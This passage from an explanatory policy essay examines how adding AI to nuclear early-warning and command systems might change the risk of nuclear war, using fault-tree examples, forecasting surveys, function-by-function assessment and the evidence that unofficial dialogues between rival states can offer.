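Now suppose the state adds AI to its warning system. The software is better at recognising harmless events, so there are fewer false alarms. But commanders trust it more, so they are more likely to believe the remaining false alarms. Experts might agree that both effects exist but disagree about their size. The table shows the yearly risk as a multiple of the risk without AI.

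| | Commanders 1.5 times as likely to accept a false alarm | 2.5 times as likely | 4 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms fall to 20% of the old rate** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **To 40%** | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| **To 60%** | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

AI cuts the risk by 70 per cent in one corner of the table, makes no difference in the middle, and more than doubles the risk in the opposite corner. A Complacent and an Alarmist could accept the same tree and reach opposite conclusions by choosing different cells.

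To make the comparison, an analyst needs only the two ratios, because the past number of false alarms and the likelihood of a president launching cancel out. Experiments on crews with and without the software could help estimate the second ratio. Needing only ratios is one reason to take seriously the National Academies' conclusion that relative risks may be more useful to decision-makers than absolute ones.

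But the relative change applies only to the risk of war from false alarms. If the yearly risk from all causes were one in 1,000, doubling the risk from false alarms would raise the total by only 10 per cent.

### When the steps are connected

Multiplying the steps with fixed numbers assumes that an alarm that passes one check is no more likely than any other to pass the next. The National Academies list unjustified assumptions of independence among the common errors in risk analysis. In the example without AI, one false alarm in 1,000 passes both the second sensor and the commanders. Suppose one alarm in 100 has a cause that fools both, such as a fault in a program that processes all the sensor data. The share that passes both checks would rise to about 11 in 1,000, and the yearly risk would be about 11 times as high.

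A crisis can also change several steps at once. Barrett and colleagues assumed that in calm times both countries would want satellites and radar to agree before considering a launch, but that in a crisis one of them might be enough. Suppose a country spends 1 per cent of its time in crisis, and that each of the three probabilities in the tree is five times as high during a crisis. The risk is then 125 times the normal level, so crises account for more than half of the total. An AI system that performed well on ordinary days could still make the country less safe if it performed badly in a crisis.

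Barrett and colleagues gave each uncertain input a range of possible values. They then used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value from every range and calculates the risk. This produced a spread of estimates instead of one number, but the spread is only as reliable as the ranges and the fault tree used to calculate it. Their data on false alarms came from American systems between 1977 and 1983, and they assumed that Russian systems worked in much the same way.

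A tree also leaves out whatever its designers did not think of. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the second part of the study, says that a reliable analysis must in principle describe every way the present could lead to the outcome of concern. Nobody can do that for a technology that states are still learning to use. More research may even increase uncertainty by revealing a new way for the system to fail.

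### Putting a number on nuclear war

Other forecasters try to estimate the whole risk at once. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* notes that such estimates rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has long studied nuclear risk, proposed a way to narrow the range. He begins with a figure clearly too high, such as 1 per cent a day, and one clearly too low, such as one in a million a year. He then moves each towards the other by factors of ten until he reaches values he can't easily rule out. His own estimate is about 1 per cent a year, give or take a factor of ten.

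Hellman argues that even such a crude estimate is useful. At 1 per cent a year, a child born today who lived for 85 years would have a 57 per cent chance of experiencing a nuclear war. At one in 100 million a year, the risk would be similar to that of an extinction-level asteroid strike, and he would find it acceptable. But if his estimate is ten times too high, the child's chance is about 8 per cent, and if it is ten times too low, nuclear war is almost certain in the child's lifetime. With an estimate this uncertain, analysts could not tell whether AI had doubled or halved the risk.

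In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Respondents estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent among the experts and 1 per cent among the superforecasters. The question covered nuclear war from any cause, so the estimates don't show how much of the risk either group attributed to AI.

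It is hard to say which group to believe. According to the National Academies, superforecasters often do better than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. But they did so on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody can build a track record of predicting nuclear wars. If no nuclear war happens by 2045, that will be little evidence for one group over the other, because both thought it unlikely.

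An older survey shows the same difficulty. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar asked national-security experts for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and their average answer was 29 per cent. No attack happened. The experts may have been far too pessimistic, but even if the chance really was 29 per cent, there was a 71 per cent chance of no attack. Barrett and colleagues used Lugar's survey as one source for their estimates of nuclear terrorism, so a doubtful expert judgement can seem more reliable once it is part of a mathematical model.

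To isolate the effect of AI, organisers could ask forecasters how likely nuclear war is if several states adopt AI in their warning systems, and how likely it is if none do. The difference might still mislead, because frightened states may be more likely both to adopt AI and to go to war. Organisers would have to ask forecasters to compare the same states, in the same situation, with and without AI in their warning systems.

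Forecasts of smaller, short-term events are easier to score. A panel could estimate the chance that by the end of 2028 a nuclear-armed state will admit to a false alarm involving AI, or that two such states will agree on a definition of human control. Bad scores would be a reason to trust a forecaster less, although good scores would not prove that she understood nuclear war.

### One function at a time

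The main advice from the 2026 roundtable was to specify the nuclear function, the system and the human role before judging the risk. This breaks the question of how AI affects nuclear stability into many smaller ones. For warning software, for example, a panel would need to know whether an officer has to confirm an alarm by other means before passing it on.

Hruby and Miller had already used much the same approach. They judged AI fairly safe for making communications more reliable, but highly risky for automatic retaliation and for fully autonomous nuclear weapons, which they thought states should ban until the technology was better understood. They also stressed that the level of risk depends on the geopolitical situation as well as the application. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) asks the European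 Union to fund research to identify the high-risk uses.

The approach lets people who disagree about AI in general agree about maintenance software, and it directs attention to the most dangerous uses. It also matches experts to questions they can answer.

But AI systems that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as Austin Long noted in his background paper for the roundtable. He rates planning among the less risky uses of AI, but points out that software that rapidly produces new attack options could cause trouble for the leaders who have to choose among them. He therefore wants states to assess AI across all nuclear command functions together.

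Suppose a warning program reports a 70 per cent chance of an attack. A planning program takes the attack as given and prepares responses. A third program condenses those plans into a one-page briefing and leaves out the 70 per cent. Each program has done its job and might have passed its own test, but the president reads a briefing that presents a probable attack as certain.

Testing every combination would be impractical. The eight functions the roundtable listed make 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, even without counting the different systems within each function. Assessors could start with systems that pass information to each other, or that share a supplier, model or data source, since one fault could affect them all. They could then run an exercise from first alarm to final order and compare what the sensors reported with what the leader believed.

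The tasks given to a system also change. A tool that an armed force approves for sorting maintenance reports may later help to judge which missiles are ready to fire. The Federation of American Scientists recommends "firebreaks", which would require new tests and fresh permission before a tool is moved to a more sensitive task. Without them, a correct assessment of each function could be out of date within a year.

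### What rivals say in private

American panels can't establish what Russian or Chinese officials believe, but unofficial dialogues offer some evidence. Academics and former officials from rival states meet in track 2 dialogues without representing their governments. Track 1.5 dialogues also include serving officials, usually in a personal capacity. The Federation of American Scientists recommends holding both kinds regularly.

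These meetings have sometimes revealed beliefs that surprised the other side. In 1964, at one of the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Soviet participants at the meeting, held in India, disagreed because they saw defence as harmless. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, said much the same to President Johnson in 1967, so the Soviet scientists' view had reflected their government's on this point. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Historians disagree about how much the scientists' meetings contributed to the change.

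Conversations have a great advantage over published articles because people can ask follow-up questions. If a Chinese expert says that American AI threatens China's mobile launchers, an American can ask which sensors worry her, when she expects them to work and whether officers in the missile force agree. Participants can also describe their second-order beliefs directly, such as what they think Washington thinks.

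The experts who attend these meetings are an unusual sample. They tend to speak English and favour cooperation, and a government may decide who can travel. They may know little about their country's secret programmes, and those who know more can't talk about them. Some will repeat the official position because they expect colleagues to report what they say. Others may overstate or hide their country's fears, as governments sometimes do in official texts. Most meetings also forbid participants to quote each other by name, which encourages frankness but prevents outsiders from checking the claims.

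Dialogues can also change the beliefs that analysts hope to observe. If American participants spend a day explaining how AI might find mobile launchers, their Chinese counterparts may go home more worried. If the concern later appears in a Chinese journal, analysts may mistake it for independent evidence.

Organisers could reduce this problem by asking each participant to write down answers before anyone speaks, then asking again at the end. The first answers would show what participants believed on arrival, and any changes would show what they had picked up from each other. Analysts could also compare what participants say abroad with what they write at home for their own armed forces. An expert who expresses alarm only to foreigners may be bargaining, but he probably means it if he says the same at home, where it could lose him support.
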